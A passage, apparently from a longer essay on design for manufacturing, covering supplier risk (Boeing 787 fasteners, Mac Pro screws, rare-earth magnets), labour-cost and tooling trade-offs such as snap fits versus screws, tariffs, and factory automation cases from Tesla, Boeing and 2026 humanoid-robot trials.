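Inspection similarly discourages suppliers from overstating their precision, since they gain little by exaggerating if the buyer will measure the parts and send back the bad ones. It is harder to control the priority a supplier gives an order. A penalty of $5,000 a week for late delivery will not stop a shop from putting another customer's rush order first if it can earn $50,000 more by doing so, and no contract can make a bankrupt supplier deliver. The purchasing staff who write the penalty clause still need some idea of what the supplier wants, but the design system can work with their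 list of approved sources and the switching cost for each part.

### The Boeing 787

Boeing relied on outside firms more for the 787 than for any of its earlier airliners. It contracted out 70% of production, AviationPros reports. Partners around the world built and preassembled large sections, and often did much of the detailed design. Boeing planned to join the sections in Everett, Washington. The aircraft first flew in December 2009, more than two years late.

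*787 ride gets bumpy* (Gillespie, 2007) describes an early problem, a gap of 0.3 inches (about 7.6 mm) where the left side of the nose section failed to line up with the fuselage behind it. Boeing fixed the gap quickly but had more trouble with fasteners, which were in short supply across the industry. When Boeing showed the first 787 to the public in July 2007, 1,000 temporary fasteners were holding it together, according to SCDigest. By September, FlightGlobal was reporting that Boeing was short of thousands of types of fastener.

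A Boeing spokesman told Global Fastener News (2007) that the company had known about the shortage for months, and one of the programme's executives had labelled it "high risk". Boeing went ahead with temporary fasteners, intending to replace them later. But FlightGlobal reported that the subcontractors had not supplied proper documentation, which made it hard for mechanics in Everett to find the temporary fasteners and work out what should replace them. AviationPros' *Delay imperils Dreamliner's delivery date* says Boeing's decision to ship some components out of sequence made both problems worse.

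Much of the work that partners should have finished came back to Everett because they couldn't finish it or had done it badly. When Boeing announced another three-month delay in January 2008, the head of the 787 programme, Pat Shanahan, said that the recent problem was the partners and not a shortage of parts. *New delay for Dreamliner* (Stock, 2008) quotes him as saying that "we underestimated how much time it would take to complete someone else's work." FlightGlobal reported that later that year Boeing found it had to reinstall slightly under 3% of all the fasteners in its production system because of a manufacturing error, which affected about two dozen sets of aircraft sections. In *Boeing Schedules 787 Dreamliner First Flight for Second Quarter 2009* (AviationPros, 2008), Boeing blamed both this repair and a strike by its machinists for the new first-flight schedule.

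Many of these explanations come from Boeing, whose executives had a reason to blame other firms. CALCE's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX*, a University of Maryland summary of a later article, puts more of the blame on Boeing's "light-touch" control of its suppliers. In both accounts, partners delivered work that wasn't ready, but the accounts differ on who should have noticed.

Using fewer types of fastener would probably have reduced the problem, because Boeing could have moved stock between sections instead of waiting for a particular size. Boeing couldn't easily have avoided titanium, because aluminium fasteners corrode in contact with the carbon fibre that makes up much of the airframe. Fewer types also wouldn't have given the fastener makers more capacity. SCDigest reports that some people blamed one Alcoa division, while others thought suppliers were unprepared for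 a surge in aircraft orders after the terrorist attacks of 2001 and were slow to expand. A table of lead times from a few years earlier would have misled a designer. To foresee the shortage at the drawing stage, the designer would have needed to forecast how many fasteners the whole industry would order in 2007 and whether the makers would invest in time to meet the demand.

Another design is much less likely to have prevented the unfinished work. Fine and Whitney had used aircraft as their example of a product whose parts have to be designed together, since wings can't be bought off the shelf. They considered this the worst kind of product to outsource if the buyer also depends on the supplier for knowledge. Simpler joints between sections would have helped Boeing check each section on arrival. But Boeing's managers decided how closely to supervise the partners and whether to accept incomplete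 sections. A designer would have had to predict which partners would fall behind and whether they would admit it.

A working aircraft design doesn't guarantee that the supply chain can produce it in quantity. In October 2007, Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, said that the company remained "confident in the design of the 787", in an announcement that Airframer republished. He was right that the aircraft could fly, but Fortune traced most of the delay to a handful of suppliers that couldn't increase production fast enough.

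### The screws in the Mac Pro

In 2012, Apple decided to assemble the Mac Pro, its most powerful desktop computer, in Texas. The design needed what Gizmodo calls a custom screw, and Apple depended on a single machine shop that could make only 1,000 a day. Reisinger (2019), in *Now We Know Why Apple Had Trouble Mass Producing the Mac Pro*, reports that the shortage delayed sales by several months. The shop's owner delivered screws in his own car to try to keep up, and Apple eventually ordered screws from China. Reisinger was summarising a New York Times report published seven years after the events, and Apple did not immediately respond to his request for comment.

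If each computer needed ten of these screws, the shop could have supplied enough for only 100 computers a day. A standard catalogue screw would almost certainly have avoided the problem, unless the custom one did something no standard screw could. The designer could have chosen it using only a table that listed whether each screw was a stock item and, if not, how many a day the shops near the factory could make.

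Those entries have to be for the place where the product will be built. Apple was used to working with suppliers in China, where the screws were easier to get, so a custom screw may have been a reasonable choice for a computer built there. The same design became harder to build when the assembly line moved to Texas. A design system that learned from Apple's earlier products would have learned that custom screws are easy to buy.

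Apple could also have asked the shop to expand, but an owner who buys more machines for a single customer needs to believe that the orders will last. If Apple returned to its Chinese suppliers after a year, the shop would be left with the machines. Apple could have reduced that fear by guaranteeing an order quantity or paying for the machines, and the designer then wouldn't have needed to guess whether the owner would expand.

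Apple is now trying something closer to Toyota's approach of developing suppliers that can do the work. In August 2026, it opened a centre in Houston that gives free training to small and medium-sized manufacturers, including sessions on final assembly and on designing circuit boards for assembly, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Apple Opens Advanced Manufacturing Center in Houston* (2026). The centre shares a site with a factory that was due to start making the Mac mini, a small desktop computer, later in the year. It is too early to know whether the training will produce better suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Apple to produce Mac Minis in Houston for the first time* reports that some production will continue in China and Vietnam, so Apple is not relying on the training to make the Mac mini.

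### Motors without magnets

A supplier may also be willing and able to deliver but unable to get permission. In April 2025, China restricted exports of several rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Most electric cars use such magnets in their motors. According to Autocar Professional's *EV Motor Supply Chains Shift Away From Rare Earth Reliance*, which draws on figures from the consultancy IDTechEx, China produces about 90% of the world's supply, and each motor contains 1 to 3 kg of the magnets. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Europe was importing 98% of its rare-earth magnets from China and that, according to an industry group, European efforts to find other sources offered "no short-term solutions". Several vehicle makers delayed or cut production.

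Some firms responded by trying to change the motor. An induction motor, for example, creates its magnetic field with electric current and needs no permanent magnets. TechSpot describes carmakers on both sides of the Atlantic as racing to redesign their electric powertrains, with manufacturers and researchers testing new motors and other magnetic materials. S&P Global (2025) found that 94% of electric vehicle drive motors in 2025 still used magnets. The restriction stopped some production and gave firms a strong reason to redesign, but developing a new motor and putting it into a car takes years. General Motors chose instead to secure its supply through a long-term agreement with MP Materials, an American mining company.

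A magnet-free motor would have avoided this trouble, and its designer wouldn't have had to predict what the Chinese government would do. The share of magnets that came from one country was published, and a simple rule against depending on a single country for more than, say, 80% of a material would have ruled them out. But the rule isn't enough to judge whether the protection is worthwhile. Magnet motors are usually lighter and more efficient, so cars without them would usually be a little heavier and less efficient even if no restriction ever came. The Chinese restriction began to ease in July 2025, when export licences started to come through. To choose between the motors, someone has to estimate how likely another restriction is and how long it would last. A design system can take that estimate as an input, but whoever supplies it has to consider a government's aims.

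The published number can also hide a particular firm's exposure. An opinion article in Electric & Hybrid Vehicle Technology International claims that a few distributors were reselling Chinese magnets as part of what looked like ordinary domestic supply, and that many customers found out only when deliveries stopped. A designer who looked up those distributors in a table of approved sources would have seen domestic addresses. The buyer needed to get proof of which plant had made the magnets.

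## Estimating labour cost and choosing between designs

Once every part has a source and a price, a manufacturability review can add up the product's cost. Designers use the total mainly to compare working designs. Which one is cheapest can depend on wages, which are not in the drawings.

Suppose a company moulds a small plastic product, assembles it by hand and expects to sell 100,000. With illustrative prices, the cost of each unit is:

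| Cost | Calculation | Per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 100 g of plastic at $2 a kilogram, with 10% wasted | $0.22 |
| Machine time | 30 seconds at $40 an hour, with 98% of parts good | $0.34 |
| Tooling | A $40,000 mould spread over 100,000 units | $0.40 |
| Labour | 60 seconds of assembly at $36 an hour | $0.60 |
| Overhead | A share of rent, management and so on | $0.50 |
| Total | | $2.06 |

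Tooling cost per unit varies most with volume. The same mould adds $4.00 to each unit if the company sells 10,000, but $0.04 if it sells a million. *Facilitating Design for Assembly Through the Adoption of a Comprehensive Design Methodology* (Desai and Mital, 2010) treats the labour cost of assembling each unit by hand as more or less constant at any volume, leaving aside the effect of practice.

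At $36 an hour, a second of labour costs one cent, which is a lot for a small product. BYU-Idaho's *Case Study 12.1 Estimating the Cost of an Injection-Molded Pocket Knife* puts the material at $12.20 per 1,000, so the material for one costs about as much as 1.2 seconds of labour.

Whitney gives some rough figures for labour's share of cost: 5% for video recorders, 7% for car engines, 25% for minicomputers and 40% for fighter planes. These figures are historical, and he calls most of them "pretty crude" because companies mostly don't know their costs. He also warns that the figures would change if they included the labour in purchased parts. Those parts made up 90% of the cost of a video recorder. If a quarter of what the company paid for them went to its suppliers' workers, labour's share would rise from 5% to 27.5%.

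Labour's share of the cost also depends on where the work happens. It is 29% in the table above, but would be 4% for the same product if labour cost $3.60 an hour.

When labour is a small share of the total cost, a firm may look for savings only in the price of each part. According to Assembly Magazine's *Countering Old-School Views on Design* (2016), this older approach has returned and is undoing gains from design for assembly. If labour costs $36 an hour, a part that is two cents cheaper but takes three seconds longer to fit raises the total cost by one cent. At $3.60 an hour, the extra time costs only 0.3 cents, so the cheaper part saves money.

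### Snap fits or screws

The labour rate can matter a lot when choosing between screws and snap fits. Suppose replacing the screws in a moulded cover with plastic hooks would save the assembler 30 seconds. The hooks have undercuts, shapes that stop the part from sliding straight out of the mould, so the mould needs two extra moving pieces to release it, each with its own actuator.

For the price of an actuator, a designer can use a formula from Fagade and Kazmer (2000), in *Early cost estimation for injection molded components*, which they first published in 1999. They collected 75 mould makers' quotes for 30 parts and fitted this equation to the average quote for each part:

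$$\text{mould cost} = 22{,}500 + 0.82S + 30D + 2{,}940A + 7{,}630F + 5{,}470H$$

*S* is the volume in cubic centimetres of the smallest box that would hold the part, *D* is the number of dimensions on the drawing, and *A* is the number of actuators. *F* is 1 if the part needs a high-polish finish, and *H* is 1 if it needs tight tolerances; otherwise each is 0. The equation accounts for 91% of the variation in the average quotes.

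Two actuators add $5,880. The number of units that recovers this is the extra cost divided by the labour saved on each one:

| Labour rate | Saving per unit | Units needed to recover $5,880 |
|---|---|---|
| $36 an hour | 30 cents | 19,600 |
| $3.60 an hour | 3 cents | 196,000 |

A company that plans to make 50,000 units should choose snap fits at the first labour rate and screws at the second. The snap-fit hooks bend the same way in both factories, so the company couldn't use a physics simulator to choose between the designs.

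The $2,940 is uncertain. The mould maker Protolabs (2022) says a single side action (a moving piece of this kind) might add $1,500 or more. At $1,500 each, the break-even volumes fall to 10,000 and 100,000. Fagade and Kazmer also tried a simpler version of their equation, using only size and number of dimensions, on two further parts. It came within 4% of the average quote for one mould but estimated $30,600 for the other, which had an average quote of $17,300. A designer who has a real quote should use it instead of the estimate.

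Small omitted costs matter much more when labour is cheap. The break-even volumes above exclude the price of the screws. If the snap fits also eliminate two screws at a cent each, the break-even volume at $3.60 an hour falls from 196,000 to about 118,000. If the moving pieces instead lengthen the moulding cycle by two seconds on a $40-an-hour machine, it rises to 756,000. At $36 an hour, either change alters the break-even volume by less than 10%.

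The tenfold gap also depends on both factories paying the same price for the mould. Boothroyd and Dewhurst's method estimates mould cost by multiplying toolmaking hours by a shop rate, which includes wages. If toolmakers' pay fell by the same 90% as assemblers' pay, and the extra $5,880 were all toolmakers' labour, the break-even volume would be 19,600 in both places. A single mould price is still a fair assumption, because a factory can import moulds much more easily than assembly labour. The Massachusetts moulding firm that supplied Fagade and Kazmer's data got its quotes from the United States, Canada, Spain and Taiwan.

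### What a labour rate contains

The $0.04 per second in Whitney's spreadsheet equals $144 an hour. This is probably a placeholder, since he tells students to enter their own rate. A designer who kept it would calculate that the snap fits pay for themselves after 4,900 units.

The usual way to estimate labour cost is to multiply assembly time by a fully burdened rate, which includes overhead as well as pay, according to DFMA, the company that sells Boothroyd and Dewhurst's software. Desai and Mital list benefits, compensation for injury and fatigue, and keeping the workplace clean and healthy among the labour costs of manual assembly.

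Accountants have some freedom over how much overhead to include, and their choice can affect the design. Suppose that $24 of the $36 is pay and benefits, and $12 is a share of the rent and the managers' salaries. Saving an hour of assembly doesn't reduce the rent or those salaries, so the company saves only $24, and the snap fits need 29,400 units to pay for themselves instead of 19,600. The company saves even the $24 only if it can use the time or stop paying for it, and not if the assembler spends the extra 30 seconds waiting for the next product to come down the line.

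Pay depends on law and bargaining. A minimum wage sets a floor, and where overtime is paid at time and a half, the same worker costs more in a busy month. A union contract may fix the rate until it expires and the two sides bargain again. If the factory is abroad, labour cost also changes with the exchange rate. If local wages stay the same, a 20% rise in the local currency raises labour cost from $3.60 to $4.32 an hour and lowers the break-even volume from 196,000 to about 163,000.

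The design system still needs only the resulting rate, which the finance department can supply. DFMA now advertises costing data for 22 countries, so a designer can get a table of rates rather than just one. But whoever supplies the rate should also say what it includes, where it applies and how long it is likely to stay valid.

### Coffee makers in six factories

A low wage doesn't always mean cheap assembly, because workers in one plant may be slower or make more mistakes than in another. Ulrich and Pearson (1993), in *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, put this into their estimate of assembly cost:

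$$\text{assembly cost} = \frac{\text{assembly time} \times \text{labour rate}}{\text{productivity} \times \text{yield}}$$

The assembly time comes from the Boothroyd-Dewhurst charts. Productivity is how fast a plant's workers assemble products relative to those charts, and yield is the fraction of products that they assemble correctly. If workers on $3.60 an hour had a productivity of 0.5 and a yield of 0.9, each hour of chart time would cost $8.00. The snap fits would then pay for themselves after 88,200 units, less than half the earlier figure.

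Ulrich and Pearson wanted to test the popular claim that design determines about 80% of a product's manufacturing cost. They traced one version of it to a study at Ford, where an employee told them it was "just an informal survey". Another version came from Rolls-Royce, whose engineers had found that 80% of their *opportunities to reduce cost* required a design change, which is a different claim.

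Ulrich and Pearson took apart 18 drip coffee makers that did the same job. They counted the parts, estimated assembly and tooling times, and got suppliers' prices for the bought components. They then calculated what each design would cost in six hypothetical plants, one well run and one poorly run in each of a low-, medium- and high-cost economy. The choice of plant affected cost slightly more than the choice of design. That result depends on the plants they imagined, and the model omits much of the usual overhead, including purchasing and quality control.

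The most expensive design, a Krups, would cost $14.54 in the poorly run plant in the high-cost economy. Moving production to a poorly run plant in the low-cost economy would reduce that to $9.73. Keeping the original plant and switching to a design like one of Rowenta's would reduce it to $9.72. Redesigning the product would therefore save as much as moving the factory, before counting the cost of making either change.

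The Rowenta was also cheaper in the well-run, low-cost plant, at $4.98 against $8.06, so a designer choosing between these two wouldn't have needed to know the wage. The labour rate affects a choice when one design saves labour by using more of something else, as the snap fits do, and the costs are close enough for the rate to change which design is cheaper.

Manufacturers did not seem to adjust their designs to local wages. The five coffee makers from China, Taiwan and Mexico took an estimated 0.105 hours to assemble on average, compared with 0.109 for the seven from the United States and 0.094 for the six from Germany. Ulrich and Pearson did not consider the differences significant. The firms may have ignored wages, but high production volume could also explain the similar times. Ulrich and Pearson assumed production of a million units a year. At that volume, the two extra actuators would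 pay for themselves within a year at any labour rate above 71 cents an hour, so a low-wage factory would have much the same reason to save labour as a German one.

### When the cheaper design is late

Unit cost doesn't include the cost of a delayed launch. *Including the Value of Time in Design-for-Manufacturing Decision Making* (Ulrich, Sartorius and colleagues, 1993) criticises the usual advice to combine parts because it leaves out this cost. Combining parts often makes a product cheaper, but complex parts typically need tooling that takes a long time to make, which can delay the launch. The paper presents an economic model that weighs the lower unit cost against the longer development time, and applies it in a field study of Polaroid cameras.

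According to King (1999), in *A Method of Comparing the Costs of Platform and Unique Product Design*, Polaroid had long sold its instant cameras at or below cost and made its money on the film. A late camera therefore also delayed profitable film sales, an effect that a designer who looked only at the camera's manufacturing cost would miss.

Fagade and Kazmer's data give some idea of how long the delay might be. They also fitted an equation to the lead times in the mould makers' quotes:

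$$\text{lead time in weeks} = 13 + 0.000055S + 0.007D$$

Suppose a toy has two moulded parts with 150 dimensions each, and the designer combines them into one part with 300. The mould makers could have worked on two separate moulds at the same time, so the delay is the extra time the combined mould takes compared with the slower of the two, which is 1.05 weeks. According to the cost equation, the combined mould also saves $22,500, because the company pays the basic price of one mould instead of two. If the change saves ten seconds of assembly on each of 100,000 toys, it saves another $10,000 in labour at $36 an hour.

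The combined part therefore saves $32,500 if the launch date doesn't change. But if the mould delays the launch, and the toy earns $50,000 of profit a week in a season that ends at Christmas, this costs the company $52,500 and leaves it $20,000 worse off. If the electronics will be late anyway, the extra week for the mould costs nothing.

Combining parts may not save even the $22,500. Fagade and Kazmer warn that one complex mould can cost more than several simple ones, but their equation can't easily produce that result because it adds the same $30 for every dimension. Boothroyd's model, which Whitney also mentions, uses a complexity factor equal to the number of features raised to the power 1.24. If two parts with equal numbers of features are combined, the new part's factor is 18% higher than the sum of the two original factors.

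When a product is urgent, Fagade and Kazmer suggest launching it with simple parts and combining them later, when demand is steady and the company has to order new moulds anyway. Ulrich's team gives similar advice, in a scheme that Whitney reproduces, for urgent products with high volume, such as notebook computers and toys. The team recommends simplifying the most complex part and choosing processes with fast tooling for the remaining complex parts. For urgent products with low volume, such as telecommunications equipment, it recommends avoiding slow tooling altogether.

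A week's delay can cost far more than $50,000. Clark (1987) gives the example of a successful car that sells 200,000 a year for five years at a wholesale price of $7,500. At an interest rate of 10%, launching four months late reduces the present value of that revenue by almost $200 million. Clark estimates that up to 60% of this would be lost profit, or nearly $1 million for each day of delay. He chose the interest rate arbitrarily, and the calculation assumes that every customer waits. If some buy a rival's car instead, the loss is larger.

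Estimating the cost of a week's delay requires predicting what customers and competitors will do. Lead time also depends partly on human behaviour. Fagade and Kazmer's equation explains only 70% of the variation in lead time, and they suggest that the rest may depend partly on whether a mould maker has machines free or will hurry a job to win a customer.

### How a tariff can change the design

A tariff can reverse the choice between the snap fits and the screws without changing either wage. Suppose the company will sell 50,000 units at home and can assemble them either there, where labour costs $36 an hour, or abroad, where it costs $3.60. Each unit has $20 of parts and takes ten minutes to assemble with screws, or nine and a half with snap fits. Shipping from abroad costs $1 a unit. The home government is considering a 21% tariff on the cost of the finished product, excluding shipping.

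| Where and how the company assembles | Cost with no tariff | Cost with a 21% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad, with screws | $21.60 | $25.93 |
| Abroad, with snap fits | $21.69 | $26.03 |
| At home, with screws | $26.00 | $26.00 |
| At home, with snap fits | $25.82 | $25.82 |

The tariff changes the cheapest choice from assembling abroad with screws to assembling at home with snap fits. The company has to consider the site and the design together to see this. If its managers compared the two sites using only the existing screw design, they would stay abroad, at $25.93 a unit instead of $26.00. If its designers had only the foreign labour rate, they would keep the screws. Each group would have chosen correctly given its information, but the company would still pay 11 cents too much per unit.

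This result assumes that the $20 of parts are made at home or enter the country free of duty. If the government charged 21% on the parts as well, assembling at home with snap fits would cost $30.02, and the company would do better to keep assembling abroad with screws. The tariff must also last long enough for the company to recover the cost of the actuators, which takes 19,600 units at home. If the government drops the tariff sooner and assembly moves abroad again, the company saves only three cents a unit on the rest of the run.

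### How far one number goes

If the factory and the production volume are fixed, one labour rate is enough to rank designs. A small error in it matters only if two designs are nearly equal. The design system can even work without the rate, by calculating the wage at which the choice changes:

$$\text{break-even labour rate} = \frac{3600 \times \text{extra tooling cost}}{\text{seconds saved} \times \text{number of units}}$$

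For the snap fits and 50,000 units, this is $14.11 an hour. A manager who knows only that local assemblers cost between $25 and $40 an hour can choose the snap fits with confidence. If the range were $10 to $20, the manager would need a more precise figure.

To choose between sites, the company needs each site's labour rate, productivity, yield, shipping costs and tariffs. A table of these figures is enough, provided the company's arrival doesn't change them. A plant that needs 50 assemblers in a large city will probably have little effect on wages, but one that needs 5,000 in a small town may have to offer higher pay to attract them, and other employers may then raise theirs. The table only gives the rate before the plant opened, so the company would need a model of how local wages respond to its hiring to estimate the rate afterwards.

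Wage changes can also alter which design is cheaper, even if the factory never moves. Suppose the company will make 20,000 units a year for eight years at the low-wage site. If the rate stays at $3.60, the snap fits save $4,800 of labour in total, which doesn't cover the $5,880 for the actuators. If wages rise by 5% a year, the saving is about $5,730, still slightly too little. If they rise by 10% a year, it is about $6,860, which is enough to cover the actuators, ignoring interest on the money spent on the mould. The designer has to choose before the first unit is made, when nobody knows how fast wages will rise.

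Over those 160,000 units, the snap fits save money if labour costs more than a break-even rate of $4.41 an hour on average, again ignoring interest. The design system can calculate that rate from the mould price and the seconds saved. Future wages depend on employers, unions and governments, but the company can ask an economist or a local manager to forecast them, so the design system doesn't need a model of those groups to make this comparison.

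## Replacing assembly workers with robots

A company that can't forecast its assemblers' wages could try to replace them with machines. The designer would then not need to know how far a worker can reach, how much a worker can lift or whether a tired worker will fit a bracket backwards. This partly helps a design system that knows little about people, but machines need their own design rules, and people still have to build and repair the machines.

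### Designing for a feeder and a gripper

According to Whitney, a person can easily turn a half-built product over or spot a bad part at a glance, while a machine is better at picking up tiny parts and using tools like tweezers.

A worker can take a screw from a bin whichever way it lies, but most automatic assembly machines need a *feeder* to deliver each part to the same place, the same way round. One common type is a vibrating bowl that shakes parts up a track, where ledges and gaps knock any that lie the wrong way back into the bowl. The track can sort parts only by their outline or balance. If a cap has a groove inside one end, a worker can look inside to tell the ends apart, but the designer may have to add a step to the outside of the cap so that the feeder can orient it.

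Whitney notes that parts jam most often in feeder tracks, and he quotes a maxim from the car-parts maker Denso that perfect parts don't jam. Suppose a machine assembles a seven-part product every six seconds. It uses 4,200 parts in each hour of running. If one part in 1,000 is bad enough to jam, and each jam takes a minute to clear, the machine loses about four minutes for every hour it runs. If one part in 100 is bad, it loses 42 minutes. A worker assembling the product by hand would drop the bad part in a scrap bin, so a tolerance that is good enough for hand assembly may be too loose for a machine.

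Other rules change for similar reasons. A gripper works best on flat, parallel faces, and it handles stiff parts better than cables, whose loose ends could be anywhere. Turning the product over may require an extra station. A worker who is looking for scratches may also notice a crack, while an automatic line needs a sensor or a trained vision system to find it.

Engineers can measure or simulate nearly all of this without studying assembly workers. Many design rules also still apply, because chamfers, insertion from above and parts that don't tangle help both people and machines. A designer who improves a product for robots may therefore make it so easy to assemble by hand that the robots are no longer worth buying.

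### How cost varies with volume

Desai and Mital compare three ways to assemble a product. Assembly by hand needs little investment and costs about the same per unit at any volume. Fixed automation uses a machine built for one product, so its cost per unit falls as volume rises. Robots are more flexible, and their cost per unit can rise or fall with volume.

Desai and Mital's graph shows only the shapes of these curves, but illustrative prices show where they might cross. Suppose a product will sell for four years and takes 60 seconds to assemble by hand, with labor costing $36 an hour. A robot cell costs $150,000, can assemble a million units in those four years and costs $0.20 a unit to run. A fixed machine costs $600,000, can assemble ten million units in the same period and costs $0.05 a unit to run.

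| Units over four years | By hand | Robot cells | Fixed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.60 | $1.70 | $6.05 |
| 1 million | $0.60 | $0.35 | $0.65 |
| 10 million | $0.60 | $0.35 | $0.11 |

Hand assembly is cheapest below 375,000 units, robots are cheapest from there to two million, and the fixed machine is cheapest above that. The robots' cost per unit falls as production approaches a cell's capacity, then jumps when the company has to buy another cell. At 1.1 million units, robot assembly costs $0.47 per unit. At a labour rate of $3.60 an hour, hand assembly would cost $0.06 per unit, and the robots would never pay for themselves.

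The designer therefore needs a sales forecast before choosing a set of rules. The product also has to stay the same for long enough, because a change to one part can make a fixed machine useless, while a robot may need only a new program and gripper. The estimated running costs hold only if the machines work reliably, which they didn't in two well-known cases.

### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla planned to build its Model 3 car with far more automation than usual. By the end of March 2018 it was making about 2,000 a week, short of its target of 2,500. In its letter to shareholders for that quarter, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". It had returned to manual or semi-automated work on parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of general assembly, where the components go into the painted body.

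In Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), chief executive Elon Musk described a robot with a vision system that had to pick up fibreglass mats and bond them to the top of the battery pack. It often missed a mat or put it in the wrong place, and the line kept stopping. Musk said people were far better at the job, and that the engineers who maintained the robot cost far more than workers placing the mats by hand would have.

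Tesla then tested a car without the mat and found no difference in cabin noise, so the car didn't need it. A designer using Whitney's test for necessary parts might still have kept the mat, since a sound-deadening layer has to be made of a different material. Someone had to find out whether the cabin would be louder without the mat before removing it.

The materials system failed in a different way. Tesla had designed its main general assembly line to use hundreds of robotic lifters that brought components to the cars. A quarter later, Tesla (2018) explained that the lifters were out of action too often and that the line was too densely packed, which made it hard to increase production. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla also scrapped what Musk called a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts". According to Fortune (2019), the company put up a tent outside the factory so that workers could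 do more by hand. It also built a second general assembly line with a layout like the one used for its older models.

Tesla reported that the second line roughly matched the first on quality and cost. It also put general assembly at about 3% of the car's cost, excluding components. Even if robots had done all of that work at no cost, Tesla would have saved only about 3%, while a stoppage could delay every car. These are Tesla's own figures, and they don't isolate the effect of bringing back workers, because Tesla was making other changes at the same time.

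Most of the automation stayed, including body welding, painting and battery pack assembly. Robots also continued to do some jobs that are hard on people's bodies, such as fitting seats and wheels. Fortune (2018) reported that June that Musk said one of Tesla's biggest mistakes was automating tasks that are easy for people but very hard for robots. This is close to the contrast Whitney was teaching in 2004.

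### Boeing's 777 fuselage

Boeing began using robots to assemble the fuselage of its 777 airliner in 2015. The robots drilled holes and installed fasteners in upright panels, work that mechanics had done with hand-held tools. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019) puts the work at 60,000 rivets per aircraft, while Boeing's *777 Quality Information* gives about 50,000 fasteners.

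Conventional riveting needs a tool on each side of the panel, and Boeing struggled to synchronize the robots inside the fuselage with those outside. Workers put in more overtime and finished some jobs after the aircraft had left the factory. Reuters' *Boeing drops automation system used to build 777 jets* (2019) also cites industry sources who described rework and poor reliability.

In 2019, Boeing replaced the robots on the forward and aft sections with flex tracks. Mechanics attach a flexible track to the skin, a computer-controlled drill travels along it, and the mechanics insert the fasteners by hand. A Boeing spokesman said that this required "less work by hand and less rework" than the robots had. By his account, the more automated system had needed more manual work, presumably because people had to correct its mistakes.

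The machine still does the drilling, one of the most physically demanding tasks. Boeing had also redesigned parts of the fuselage to use fasteners that are easier to install than rivets. It kept robots on the middle section and kept *determinant assembly*, in which parts have features such as pilot holes that align them with each other instead of with a large fixture. This design change helped whether a robot or a mechanic did the fastening.

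### What robots can do in 2026

Neither case is a good guide to the limits of current robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, assessed robots that perceive their surroundings and act without human control. This excludes most factory robots, which follow a script. The review found that robots could pick varied items in warehouses with over 99% reliability, but most assembly was still confined to laboratories. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a computer case. In the nearest attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a robot handled planks while a person drove the screws.

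Companies have since reported better results in factories. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) covers a humanoid robot at the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes trials in clothing and electronics factories. Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع* reports a six-day run by the robot maker AgiBot.

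| Task | Success rate | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in four types of rigid connector | 100% | Research test, 27 seconds each | Rivière and Denain |
| Plugging flexible cables into battery packs | 99% | Claim by the battery maker CATL, at human speed | Rivière and Denain |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | About five times slower than a person | Rivière and Denain |
| Supplying nuts on a car production line | 98% | Xiaomi's claim; about 99% for people | Chip.pl |
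| Sorting flexible panels for car interiors | 90% | Xiaomi's claim | Chip.pl |
| Separating pieces of fabric | 97% | Company's claim, for one product category and fabric type | Xinhua |
| Inspecting products and handling materials | 99.99% | AgiBot's claim, over 60,000 tasks | Lebanon24 |

Robots are improving quickly. Xiaomi's went from 90.2% on the nuts in March 2026 to 98% four months later. Robots also aren't always slower than people. Xinhua describes one that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника* reports that AgiBot's robots at a tablet factory handled parts up to a centimetre out of position and worked about as fast as people.

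Handling soft materials like Tesla's mats is therefore now feasible for robots. But at a factory making 5,000 cars a week, a robot that succeeded 97% of the time would still fail on 150 mats a week. Small failure rates also add up over a product's assembly. If assembly takes 50 operations, each with an independent 98% chance of success, only 36% of products will be assembled without a failure. If each operation has a 99.9% chance, 95% will. People fail too, but they usually notice and try again. Some robots now do this as well, so a designer would want to know how often a person has to intervene. Chip.pl points out that Xiaomi's figures don't include the number of interventions.

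A larger difficulty is getting a robot to do a job it hasn't been trained for, which Rivière and Denain call the main bottleneck. A humanoid at BMW's plant in South Carolina loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 1,250 hours, but it did the same operation throughout. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when the part or its position changes. The head of the company behind the fabric robots told Xinhua that the robots still can't run an entire production flow without people.

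These newer robots also learn partly from people. Usually, someone operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times and developers then train a model on the recordings, according to an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot company Figure found its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

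General-purpose language models still need a trained robot controller. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models completed between 0% and 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when they directed a robot arm's movements themselves. The models did far better when they supervised a controller already trained to move the arm.

A controller that imitates a human operator is technically a human model, because it predicts what the operator would do next. But it mostly contains information about hands and objects, which is of little use for persuading anyone. The design system also doesn't have to contain the controller, because it can work from a table of what the robot can pick up and insert, how fast, and how often it fails.

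### The people behind the equipment

Whitney reports carmakers' informal estimates of 1,000 to 1,800 equipment parts for every product part, which suggest how much work goes into equipping a factory. At that rate, a seven-part pen needs 7,000 to 12,600 equipment parts. A pen assembled by hand would still need many of them, because the estimates cover moulds, clamps and machine tools as well as robots. The estimates don't measure how much automation adds, but replacing an assembler with a robot, a gripper and a feeder clearly increases the total.

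People have to design, install and repair each of these pieces and supply the spares. A factory may need only one or two of a particular feeder, so skilled people probably build and adjust it by hand. Its designer has to leave room for a technician's arm and make the covers light enough to lift. The equipment designer therefore needs the facts about reach and strength that the product's designer no longer needs.

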